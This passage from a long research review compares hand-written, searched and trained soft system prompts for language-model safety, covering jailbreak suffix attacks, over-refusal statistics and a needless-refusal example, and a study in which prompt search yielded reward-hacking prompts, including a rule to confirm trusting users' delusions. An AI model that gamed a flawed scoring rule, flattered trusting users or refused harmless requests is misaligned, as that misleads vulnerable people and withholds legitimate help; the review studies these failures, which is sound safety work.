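A better hand-written prompt might have closed some of the gap on the weaker models. All three of the researchers' prompts include instructions to be safe or avoid harmful content, but none includes a direct instruction to refuse harmful requests. The researchers also did not revise the text in response to Mistral v0.1's failures, as a careful developer would. They compared trained vectors with a company's standard prompt, used unchanged on models, most of which it was not written for.

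DRO made the choice of starting text much less important. On MaliciousInstruct, the three hand-written prompts had average compliance rates of 9.8%, 11.5% and 18.3% before training, and 1.6%, 1.4% and 2.3% after. Even the worst of the three, which was only two sentences long, did far better after training than any of the originals. This suggests that a developer using DRO doesn't need much skill in wording prompts.

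The examples used to train a soft prompt need to be chosen carefully. When the researchers replaced their harmful questions with instructions from AdvBench and kept the harmless "How to" questions, compliance stayed at 1.6% but the win rate dropped from 63.5% to 59.0%. The harmful and harmless requests now differed in format as well as harmfulness, and the soft prompt had probably learned the difference in format.

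### Adversarial requests

Some attackers add a string of tokens to a harmful request to stop the model refusing. Zheng and colleagues took strings that a program had optimised against Llama 2 and added them to the AdvBench instructions for all eight models. Average compliance was 54.1% with no prompt, 13.3% with the hand-written prompt, 9.4% with ordinary prompt tuning and 3.1% with DRO.

Ordinary prompt tuning helped on average but made the two safest models much more vulnerable to attacks. Llama 2 complied with 0% of the attacks with the hand-written prompt and 27% after prompt tuning, while CodeLlama's rate rose from 1% to 13%. Both rates were lower with no prompt than after tuning, at 2% for Llama 2 and 7% for CodeLlama.

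The training data may explain this, though the researchers did not test it. Ordinary prompt tuning learned partly from each model's own bad replies. Llama 2's 166 bad replies were all needless refusals, so this part of training only discouraged refusal. Mistral v0.1 had produced 1,094 harmful replies and 9 needless refusals, and its compliance under attack fell from 66% to 16%. DRO avoids the problem because it pushes the model towards refusal on every harmful question in its training set, even those the model already refused.

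These attacks were not designed to defeat the trained prompts. Someone with access to the vectors could optimise a new string against them, so the 3.1% figure is probably too optimistic for an open model whose prompt is public.

### Softness or the objective

Ordinary prompt tuning left nearly five times as much harmful compliance on AdvBench as DRO did, even though both methods learned soft prompts with the same number of vectors, the same starting text and the same training questions. A soft prompt's ability to take values that no text can therefore doesn't fully explain DRO's success.

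Zheng and colleagues also removed the terms of DRO's loss one at a time. Without L_r, compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 7.8%, not far below the hand-written prompt's 9.8%. Without L_U, compliance stayed low at 1.5%, but the win rate dropped to 52.6%. Removing L_h made little difference. The training objective therefore mattered more than whether the prompt was soft, and a soft prompt trained with a poor objective may be less useful than the hand-written prompt, or less safe under attack.

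This doesn't show that a soft prompt is unnecessary. A search program could score ordinary wordings with DRO's loss to measure how much of the gain a text prompt can achieve, but Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, provide another comparison that starts from a version of Llama 2's prompt. They trained one soft prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests and another to make it obey them. For every token, the model runs with each prompt in turn, and the method combines the resulting scores:

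score = score with the safe prompt − 0.5 × score with the harmful prompt

The method lowers a token's score if the harmful prompt makes that token more likely. Across seven models and five benchmarks, it raised the share of harmless replies to 92.4%, from 71.4% with the hand-written prompt. As with DRO, the gain was largest where the hand-written prompt had failed, at about 42 percentage points on a Llama 2 model trained without safety examples, compared with 5 on Vicuna and Mistral.

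Much of this could come from the subtraction, so the more useful tests keep the subtraction and replace the hand-written safe prompt with the trained one. On the same Llama 2 model, with the trained harmful prompt as the contrast, this switch raised the harmless share on AdvBench from 82% to 96%. But when the contrast was the request with no prompt, it lowered the share on another benchmark, HarmfulQA, from 91% to 68%. On a similar Llama 3 model, the trained safe prompt did better in every such comparison. Zhao and colleagues did not report an over-refusal rate. The method needs about twice the usual computation because the model processes two inputs.

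### Copying a guard model into 100 vectors

Many services use a guard model, a second language model that checks each reply and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Running two models takes a lot of a phone's memory and processing power. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained 100 vectors to make a single model behave as if it had a guard. The researchers work at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips.

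In training, the frozen model writes a reply y to a request x, and the guard estimates the probability α that the reply is safe. Training then adjusts the vectors W to maximise

α min(0, log[ q(y | x, W) / α ]) + (1 − α) min(0, log[ q(r | x, W) / (1 − α) ])

where r is a fixed refusal and q is the probability that the model gives with the vectors in place. Suppose the guard thinks a reply has only a 10% chance of being safe. The target probability for the refusal is then 0.9. If the model currently gives it 0.3, the right-hand term is 0.9 × ln(0.3 / 0.9), or about −0.99. It reaches zero at the target, and pushing the probability any higher earns nothing. Nobody has to label the requests because the guard does it.

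The researchers tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On two of them, the vectors raised the safety score on a set of harmful requests by 20%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, they increased computation per token by 9%, while running the guard increased it by 39%. Under a well-known role-play attack, the same model's safety score rose from 37% to 77%.

The size of the gain depends on the judge. The guard used in training and the main judge both came from the Llama Guard family. When Alfarra and colleagues used a judge from a different family, the 3-billion-parameter model already scored 95.75% without the vectors, which left little room for improvement, and 98.5% with them.

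The researchers also measured the vectors' drawbacks, both for the loss above, which they derived from total variation distance, and for an alternative based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Set-up | School maths | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52.5% | 27.25% |
| Model with guard | not reported | 35.9% |
| 100 vectors, total variation | 48.5% | 36.1% |
| 100 vectors, Kullback–Leibler | 45.1% | 84.6% |

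The vectors trained with total variation refused almost exactly as many harmless requests as the guard system they were trained to copy. Distillation passes on the guard's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. The vectors trained with Kullback–Leibler divergence refused more than twice as many, although the model, the guard and the number of vectors were the same. This is further evidence that the training objective matters more than whether the prompt consists of learned vectors or written text.

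One of the paper's examples of success is also debatable, because many people would call it a needless refusal. A user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago and got round security measures. Without the vectors, the model starts a historical overview, but with them it says it can't provide information on illegal activities.

Alfarra and colleagues compared their vectors with other kinds of training but not with a hand-written safety prompt. This is a serious omission, because a 100-token prompt would add only as much computation as 100 vectors and would take minutes to try.

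### Borderline requests

Later studies tested DRO on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it did less well. They also tested RPO, a defence that uses only real tokens and so is closer to a searched prompt. RPO alternates between improving an attack and improving a fixed suffix that resists it.

In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 harmless requests, including one that began "I bombed my test" and asked for help with an apology to a professor. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 90.9% of the requests with no defence, 85.4% with DRO and 11.8% with RPO. On three of the other four models, DRO raised the share answered, so it does not always make a model more cautious.

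DRO and RPO both lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Vicuna's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 33.9% with DRO and to 26.0% with RPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing. DRO lowered accuracy on all five models, by an average of 16 points. The win rates in the original DRO study did not show this loss, perhaps because a judge comparing everyday replies notices style more than lost knowledge. Obidov and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and did not test a hand-written prompt, which might have lowered accuracy too. Still, a loss of this size is a good reason to test a trained prompt on factual questions before using it.

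### Applying the prompt only to risky requests

To avoid needless refusals caused by safety prompts, *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier, or router, that uses the frozen model's activations to estimate how likely each request is to be safe. If the estimate is above 95%, the model answers without a safety prompt.

Otherwise, the system adds 20 learned vectors after the request. Fifteen are the same for every risky request. The other five are a blend of four prompts, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. If p_k is the router's score for category k and P_k is that category's prompt, the blend is

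P = Σ α_k P_k, where α_k = p_k / Σ p_j

If someone asks how to steal a customer's bank details and empty the account, the router might score the four categories at 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing each score by their total, 2.0, gives weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.05.

The researchers trained the vectors on pairs of replies, one safe and helpful and the other unsafe or poor, to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with safety averaged over three benchmarks.

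| Method | Safe replies to harmful requests | Over-refusal rate | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 53.2% | 1.2% | 51.0% |
| DRO | 90.7% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| RPO | 91.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| HiRoute | 93.2% | 2.5% | 48.0% |

HiRoute was slightly safer than DRO and RPO and refused far fewer harmless requests. The pattern was the same for the models Vicuna and Zephyr, where HiRoute refused 3.0% and 7.0% of harmless requests, compared with 14.5% and 16.8% for DRO.

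The design of the learned prompts affected the quality of refusals. On Mistral, a single prompt shared across all risks produced safe replies 91.5% of the time, but a judge gave those replies only 5.3 out of 10 for helpfulness. With the category prompts alone, replies scored 7.4 for helpfulness but were safe only 71.0% of the time. Combining the two achieved high safety and a helpfulness score of 7.4. When asked how to carry out a cyberattack, the model with only the shared prompt refused in one sentence, while HiRoute refused and then explained how to guard against phishing and malware.

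Average safety rose from 78.1% with 5 vectors to 93.2% with 20, then fell to 81.6% with 40. The 93.2% result came from alternating between training the category prompts and the shared prompt. With the total still at 20, training the category prompts first and the shared prompt afterwards gave 74.8%.

As in the Qualcomm study, the main comparison has no hand-written safety prompt. The most informative missing test would put a hand-written prompt behind the same router. Most harmless requests would then bypass the prompt too, which could remove much of the over-refusal it causes. A developer could also write four short passages, one for each kind of risk, and let the router choose between them. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of HiRoute's advantage comes from its learned vectors and how much from leaving harmless requests alone.

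In its ordinary yes-or-no classification, the router recognised only 80% to 89% of harmful requests, depending on the model. The 95% threshold compensates by sending doubtful requests to the safety prompts. Lowering the threshold to 50% on Mistral raised maths accuracy from 48.0% to 50.5% but cut safety on one benchmark from 95.0% to 82.0%. GPT-5.4 judged safety and helpfulness, and the researchers checked only 20 of its judgements by hand.

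Chen and colleagues tested one larger model, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Its safety rose from 92.2% to 97.7%, with over-refusal almost unchanged at 2.0%. All of these safety studies used open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and mostly tested single requests. The strongest chat models have had far more safety training, and DRO's results suggest that a soft prompt helps little with blatantly harmful requests that a model already refuses. It might still help with borderline requests or long conversations, but that would need separate tests.

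### Fairness, toxicity and honesty

Researchers have trained soft prompts for other general standards, though usually on older models and seldom against a careful hand-written prompt.

*ADEPT* (2022) trains prompt vectors to reduce social bias in a frozen model. It compares how neutral words relate to words for different groups. For example, "doctor" should be as close to words for women as to words for men. If P^a(i) describes these relations for group i, the loss is

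L = Σ JS( P^a(i) ‖ P^a(j) ) + λ L_representation

summed over pairs of groups. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The other term preserves the model's existing representations, much as L_U does in DRO. But equal distances between words do not guarantee that a chatbot will treat people fairly when it gives advice.

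The kind of soft prompt can also matter. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) tested how well models identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that either fit or contradict a stereotype. In one set of results, a prefix-tuned model scored 65.1 and 64.6 on the two kinds of sentence, a gap of 0.5. A prompt-tuned model was less accurate, scoring 56.6 and 53.3, and had a larger gap of 3.3. The study covers only biases in English and in North American culture.

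*Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) uses soft prompts to measure bias instead of reducing it. It claims that training the prompts removes the human bias that comes with writing them by hand. This claim is too strong, because people still choose and label the training examples, and the soft prompts can absorb any bias in them.

*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) compares soft prompts with written text fairly directly for reducing toxicity. It trained short soft prompts to reproduce the effects of longer written ones, including a toxic passage of about 900 tokens, then used the contrast between toxic and positive prompts to steer the model away from toxic text. Nearly all the soft prompts worked at least as well as the passages they replaced, and a single vector often worked best. The paper describes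 this result as not well understood. The single vector lost some of the passage's content but apparently kept enough of the contrast to steer the model. The effect was weaker on larger models.

*You Only Prompt Once* (2023) used prompt tuning to rewrite toxic posts in milder language. In one comparison, the rewritten posts had an average toxicity score of 0.396, compared with 0.437 with fine-tuning, but a specialised detoxification model did better than prompt tuning. This is only indirect evidence about a chatbot's own behaviour, because rewriting someone else's post is a different task from answering a hostile user politely.

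Honesty is harder to train for because someone has to know which statements are false. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023) addresses this with an artificial task on which invented answers are easy to detect. It appends learned vectors to a written system prompt, trains only the vectors on that task, and then uses the combined prompt for realistic work. If false answers in the artificial task happen to contain line breaks, the model may learn never to start a new line, so the method also trains on ordinary reference text to discourage such side effects.

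This mixture of text and vectors may also be useful for safety. A developer could keep readable rules in the text and use the vectors only to make the model follow them more reliably.

### Individual users' values

Li and Liang suggest a separate prefix for each user, which could be a way to fit a model to personal values. *PERSOMA* (2024) personalises a model with soft prompts built from the user's history, partly because pasting a long history into a text prompt takes a lot of computation. It also describes earlier methods that train separate vectors for each user or generate them from a table of facts about the person. But past choices may reflect habits that the person would rather resist, such as responding warmly to flattery.

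Recent work that measures values or sensitivities directly has used other methods. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) profiles each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity and compares seven ways of fitting a model to that profile without training. One puts guidance about the user before the request, and another has a second model rewrite the request to suit the profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared targeted text prompts with changes to the model's activations and with small trained additions to its weights. They found that the gains depended on which values a user prioritised, so an average can hide users for whom a method works badly.

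None of these studies trained a soft prompt on a user's stated values and compared it with a text prompt naming the same values. Premise 3 is therefore untested for soft prompts when value-aligned behaviour means behaviour that matches a user's stated values. Few users would supply the 200 labelled examples that DRO used, but a company could train one network on examples from many people to turn any questionnaire profile into a soft prompt. The company would then need to check the results separately for users with unusual priorities, because the training data would represent them least well.

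## Which prompts people can read, check and reuse

Premise 4, that developers lose little by not writing a prompt themselves, depends on whether people can read the prompt, whether its words explain what the model does in response, and whether it works on another model. A prompt can have any of these properties without the others. For example, the GEPA prompt that wrecked a model's maths with trivia about honey was readable but misleading.

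### The nearest words to a soft prompt

A developer can try to read a soft prompt by finding the token whose vector is closest to each trained vector and listing those tokens in order. If the result were "decline dangerous requests politely", it would seem to show what the prompt does.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that it would settle very little. They trained soft prompts to do one task while keeping the nearest words close to a text about something else. Their loss was

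ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where ℓ(p) is the soft prompt's error on the task, E(t) holds the vectors for the target text t, and L is the text's length in tokens. The number γ, which they usually set to 0.01, controls how strongly training holds the prompt near that text.

The target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences. For comparison, the researchers trained soft prompts of the same length with γ set to zero. The table gives average results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters).

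| Task | Accuracy with no target text | Accuracy near an irrelevant text | Nearest words' overlap with that text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

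One soft prompt rated film reviews as well as the unconstrained ones did, although its nearest words were a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits. Prompts constrained to stay near a correct description of the task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy, much the same as prompts near irrelevant text. So a prompt whose nearest words describe the right task won't necessarily do it well.

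The mismatch was easier to produce on larger models. Keeping a prompt near irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% on the largest. The mismatch was hard to produce with prompts of only four tokens.

Khashabi and colleagues set out to make misleading prompts, so their experiment shows that the words nearest to a prompt's vectors can mislead, but not how often they do. They tested only classification tasks on GPT-2, a small, old model. DRO, which trains safety prompts as vectors, is a more ordinary case.

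### Safety prompts that kept their original words

Zheng and colleagues took 24 prompts trained with DRO, one for each combination of eight models and three starting texts, and mapped each back to the nearest words. In 18 cases, those words were exactly the starting text. In the other six, one to three tokens had changed.

Training the vectors sometimes changed a model's behaviour far more than it changed the words nearest to them. The shortest starting text was two sentences asking for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that answers safely. On Mistral v0.1, harmful compliance was 70% with this text and 6% with the trained vectors, yet the words nearest to those vectors were the same two sentences. A developer who decoded the vectors and used those words as the prompt would therefore return to 70% harmful compliance.

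One of the six altered prompts began as an instruction not to include harmful content in answers. After training on Mistral v0.2, the token nearest to the vector for "not" was "have", so the decoded sentence seems to be a request for harmful content. But with the trained vectors, the model carried out 1% of harmful requests.

### Why nearest words are poor evidence

Converting a vector to a token discards nearly all of the vector's information. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. Every vector in the region around a token maps to that token. Khashabi and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, infinitely many soft prompts map to any given text.

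Much of the discarded information may have no effect on the model, but training searches for the part that does. DRO's vectors ended up at average distances of 0.38 to 0.90 from where they started. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a distance of 0.5 means that a typical number has changed by

0.5 / √4,096 ≈ 0.008

Suppose that the model's tendency to refuse depends on a weighted sum of these numbers, and that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. (These weights are invented.) If training moves every number by 0.008 in whichever direction raises the sum, the total change is

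4,096 × 0.05 × 0.008 ≈ 1.6

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.03. A vector can therefore stay very close to its original word while its effect on the model changes greatly.

It is therefore dangerous to trust a soft prompt because its nearest words look harmless. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows its customers a harmless decoded description. The prompt might lower the rankings of applicants from a minority group, and customers who tried it on a few CVs would miss this if none came from that group. The researchers left open whether there is a better way to translate soft prompts into language.

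A developer can still check a soft prompt by testing the model with and without it, but can't find the faulty instruction and delete it, as they could in a written prompt. The usual remedy is to add examples of the fault to the training data and train again.

### Searched prompts that look like nonsense

A prompt made of real tokens can be unreadable too. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a program that searched for strings of tokens that made a model respond as it did to ordinary prompts. Many of the strings it found looked like gibberish. Their strange tokens seemed to matter, because replacing tokens at random disrupted these strings more than it disrupted the original prompts. Neither penalising unnatural text nor allowing only common English tokens brought the strings' effects closer to those of the originals.

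*Evil twins are not that evil* analyses automatically generated prompts on six models and finds them partly intelligible. The last token often makes sense and strongly affects the output, and a small share of the earlier tokens can be removed without loss.

Programs such as GEPA and DRPO mostly produce readable prompts because a language model writes each candidate, by default in ordinary prose. Agrawal and colleagues argue that language is often a richer medium to learn from than a single numerical reward. On this view, readability helps the search work, so a developer who uses GEPA doesn't have to give up performance for readable prompts.

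### Prompts that spell out an exploit

A readable prompt is most useful when its text also shows what the search has led the model to do. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this for *reward hacking* by building three settings with deliberate flaws. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its scoring rule instead of doing what the developer wanted.

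| Setting | The model's task | What the flawed rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Targeted sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who have false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI uncritically in the past |
| Word chain | Link words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticise the chain | Hiding weak links from the judge model that reads the criticism |

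In each setting, the researchers used GEPA to search for a system prompt and separately trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning. They then compared prompts and trained models that exploited the flaw about equally often, checking whether the prompt described the exploit and whether the trained model's written reasoning mentioned it.

Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it, and the trained models mentioned it less consistently. This held in all three settings.

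One very explicit sycophancy prompt directed the model to look through a user's history and classify the user as a sceptic, who consults professionals or checks advice, or a believer, who follows advice without review. If a sceptic feared that their tiles were tracking them, the model should attribute the fear to stress or a trick of the mind, but if a believer had the same fear, the model should confirm it and talk about surveillance and quantum technology. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were treating the two groups differently.

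The researchers then had a language model delete only the lines that described the exploit. With those lines removed, the model being tested generally exploited the flaw less often. Its score under the flawed rule fell, and its score on what the researchers wanted rose. So the search had also found some useful instructions, which remained after the deletion.

A person might want to edit the result further. The shortened sycophancy prompt still told the model to cite a lack of scientific evidence, explain the idea through psychology or stress, and suggest professional help. Those instructions suit a test in which every user's idea is false or speculative, but they would produce bad advice for someone whose landlord really had hidden a camera. Anyone who reads the prompt can see this problem and correct it.

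The comparison with reinforcement learning is somewhat biased in favour of prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can exploit the flaw without reasoning about it first. They note that exploits in programming tasks usually show up in a model's reasoning, because those exploits take planning. They also knew which exploits to look for because they had planted them, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

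Even so, the study is good evidence that people can inspect and correct prompts found by search. It also shows one reason they must, because a search program will produce a rule for encouraging delusions in trusting users if the scoring rule rewards it, though few people would write such a rule themselves.

### Clutter, leftovers and strategies without words

Prompts found by search can be so cluttered that a reader overlooks the important line. In the sycophancy prompt, the rule about believers sat among instructions on bold type, headings, greetings and paragraph length. To reduce this clutter, Biddulph and Carroll automatically remove instructions that don't add to the score, which they describe in their abstract as distracting and unhelpful. Since their method keeps whatever raises the flawed score, the instruction that exploits it should remain and become easier to spot.

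Deleting the description of an exploit from a prompt didn't always remove the exploit. In one prompt for the hinted questions, the remaining text called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some of the hints were fake grading scripts, so this line made the model copy their answers more often. In the sycophancy setting, a leftover list of jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs. Even so, the model exploited the flaw less than it had with the full prompt.

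Biddulph and Carroll reply that each search produces only one prompt, so a person can examine it carefully and question anything odd. This seems right for the jargon, but the line about a grading script is harder to spot because it looks like harmless scene-setting to anyone who doesn't know what the hints contain. A developer would probably need to test the edited prompt to discover the problem.

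In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning, and the researchers accept that some strategies may be hard to express in language. They narrowed the gap by showing GEPA sample answers from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning, which helped even when they withheld that model's reasoning. They also suggest training the model that writes the prompts, or searching over whole programs that call a model several times. While a gap remains, readers can't conclude from a harmless-looking prompt that the trained model has learned nothing harmful.

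A prompt may also leave out behaviour that the model already had. In an early version of the word chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before any prompt search, so an optimised prompt did not need to mention skipping it. The researchers fixed this by asking more forcefully for objections. Similarly, Liscio and colleagues found that three models favoured self-direction over security by default, which a developer might not learn from reading the whole system prompt.

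### Moving a prompt to another model

Anyone can paste a text prompt into another model, but its effect may change. Zheng and colleagues tried the same two-sentence safety prompt on eight models. This table shows the share of 100 harmful questions to which each model gave at least one harmful reply in 20 attempts.

| Model | No prompt | Two-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 | 54% | 3% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 27% | 3% |
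| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 5% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58% | 6% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 65% | 55% |

Without a prompt, at most 4% of replies from Llama 2 and CodeLlama were harmful. The prompt almost eliminated harmful replies from Orca 2 but did little for Mistral v0.1. It worked much better on the later versions of Mistral and OpenChat than on the earlier ones, so upgrading a model can evidently change a prompt's effect as much as rewriting the prompt can.

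The DSPy software guide *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* warns that a prompt's wording can stop working when a provider updates its model, and proposes using a program to rewrite it.

Evidence from GEPA suggests that prompts found by automatic search can keep much of their benefit when reused on a different model. On GPT-4.1 Mini, prompts found on Qwen3 8B produced about 74% of the gain from prompts found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

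Soft prompts are much harder to move. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model that uses 5,120. Even when the sizes match, the numbers mean different things in different models. To see why, suppose someone rotates every vector in a model's embedding table, using a matrix Q, and adjusts the weights W of the next step to compensate. Because

(W Qᵀ)(Q x) = W x

the new model responds to every text exactly as the old one did. But a soft prompt s trained on the old model will now have the wrong effect, because the new model needs Qs. Models trained separately differ by far more than a rotation.

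A developer could try to translate between two models by using the tokens they share. If E_A(t) and E_B(t) are the vectors for token t in each model, the developer could look for the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M E_A(t) − E_B(t)‖²

and then use Ms in the second model. The difficulty is that DRO's improvement came from moving vectors a distance of roughly 0.5 away from ordinary words. If the translation is off by about that much, the words may survive while the improvement disappears. Translation might work better between two versions of one model, whose vectors are likely to be similar.

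For a new model, it is probably simpler to train the soft prompt again, because the labelled requests can be reused even if the vectors can't. Retraining with DRO takes 160 steps, which Zheng and colleagues ran on two graphics processors. It also requires new replies from the new model. Sampling 20 replies to each of 200 questions under each of four prompt conditions gives 16,000 replies, which a program can generate and score. Unless the new model is closed and accepts only text, the lack of portability therefore mostly adds computing time and repeated testing.

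### Who gets to read the prompt

A readable prompt helps only the people who can see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. Of the 1,309 system prompts the researchers collected, only 32 came from official channels. The rest came from community collections, which include prompts users had extracted from commercial products.

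In a survey of 109 English-speaking users, only 12% had no idea that system prompts existed, and the others knew or had suspected it. Some 89% wanted at least some transparency, although about a quarter of these said it depended on the situation, such as whether the advice was medical or legal. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks.

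People who want to see a prompt do not necessarily want to write one. About 79% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More wanted to set preferences, choose from ready-made options or have the prompt adapt automatically. One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" and worried about making its answers worse.

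These are stated preferences, and it is easy to ask for transparency in a survey. When participants chose what they would like to see, 27% of their choices were for the complete prompt and 23% for a summary. Many might never open either, but journalists and researchers could read a published prompt on their behalf. xAI publishes Grok's prompts in a public repository, which let Neumann and colleagues follow the company's edits over one week in July 2025, when it added and removed instructions about political incorrectness, humour and independence from Elon Musk's views.

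When a company publishes its prompt, users can recognise a rule they dislike, complain about it or choose another service, though they still don't control the text. When the company keeps the prompt secret, users have no text to check, so it makes little difference to them whether the company wrote it in English or trained it as vectors. An English prompt still helps the company's own staff and any auditors, because they can read it.

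If a company published a soft prompt in full, users would see tens of thousands of numbers. The company could summarise what those numbers do, but users couldn't check the summary against them.

Neumann and colleagues caution that people may not learn a prompt's effects by reading its published text, because models don't follow system prompts reliably, especially in long conversations. They recommend testing prompts' effects and recording who changed them, when and why. A company could keep such a record for soft prompts too, but outsiders would have to rely on the stated reasons and test results, because they would learn almost nothing by comparing two versions of the numbers that make up a soft prompt.

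### When a weaker prompt is worth accepting

Reading and testing catch different faults. A harmful rule that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 74% chance of affecting none of 300 randomly chosen test conversations. Someone who reads the prompt might find the rule in a minute, as with the instruction to encourage believers. But hardly anyone would guess from reading that a duplicated email improves a prompt, or that a remark about a grading script makes a model copy wrong answers. Testing is much better at finding effects like these.

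A rough rule can help a developer choose between a readable prompt and a more effective soft prompt. Let g be the number of percentage points by which the soft prompt lowers harmful compliance. Let q be the chance that it has a fault which testing would miss but reading would have caught, and let h be the harm from that fault, measured in the same points. The readable prompt is the better choice if

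q × h > g

For Llama 2, harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct was the same with DRO as with the hand-written prompt, so g is zero and even a small chance of a hidden fault is a reason to prefer the hand-written prompt. A fuller calculation would also include DRO's reduction in Llama 2's needless refusals. For OpenChat 3.5, g is 6 points. If a hidden fault would add 20 points of harm, the developer should prefer the hand-written prompt only if the chance of such a fault is above 30%. For Mistral v0.1, g is 28 points, so a fault that adds 20 points couldn't justify the hand-written prompt even if it were certain to exist.

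Nobody knows q or h precisely, and some faults, such as discrimination against a small group, can't be placed on this scale. But the rule still shows that a developer shouldn't accept a far less safe prompt just because it is readable, and has little reason to give up readable text on models where a soft prompt barely improves safety.

When an automatic search produces prompts in ordinary prose, a developer can usually read them and still benefit from the search. But it takes time to go through a long prompt, remove the clutter and test it again after each deletion.

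Readability should count for more when a prompt is meant to fit one person's values. A company can test a safety prompt on thousands of requests, but there may be no test set for how frank a particular novelist wants a chatbot to be. The novelist can read a line such as "prefers praise to criticism", see that it is wrong and correct it. In a soft prompt trained on past conversations, the same mistake would be hidden in the prompt's numbers, and the novelist might notice only that the chatbot had become unusually kind.
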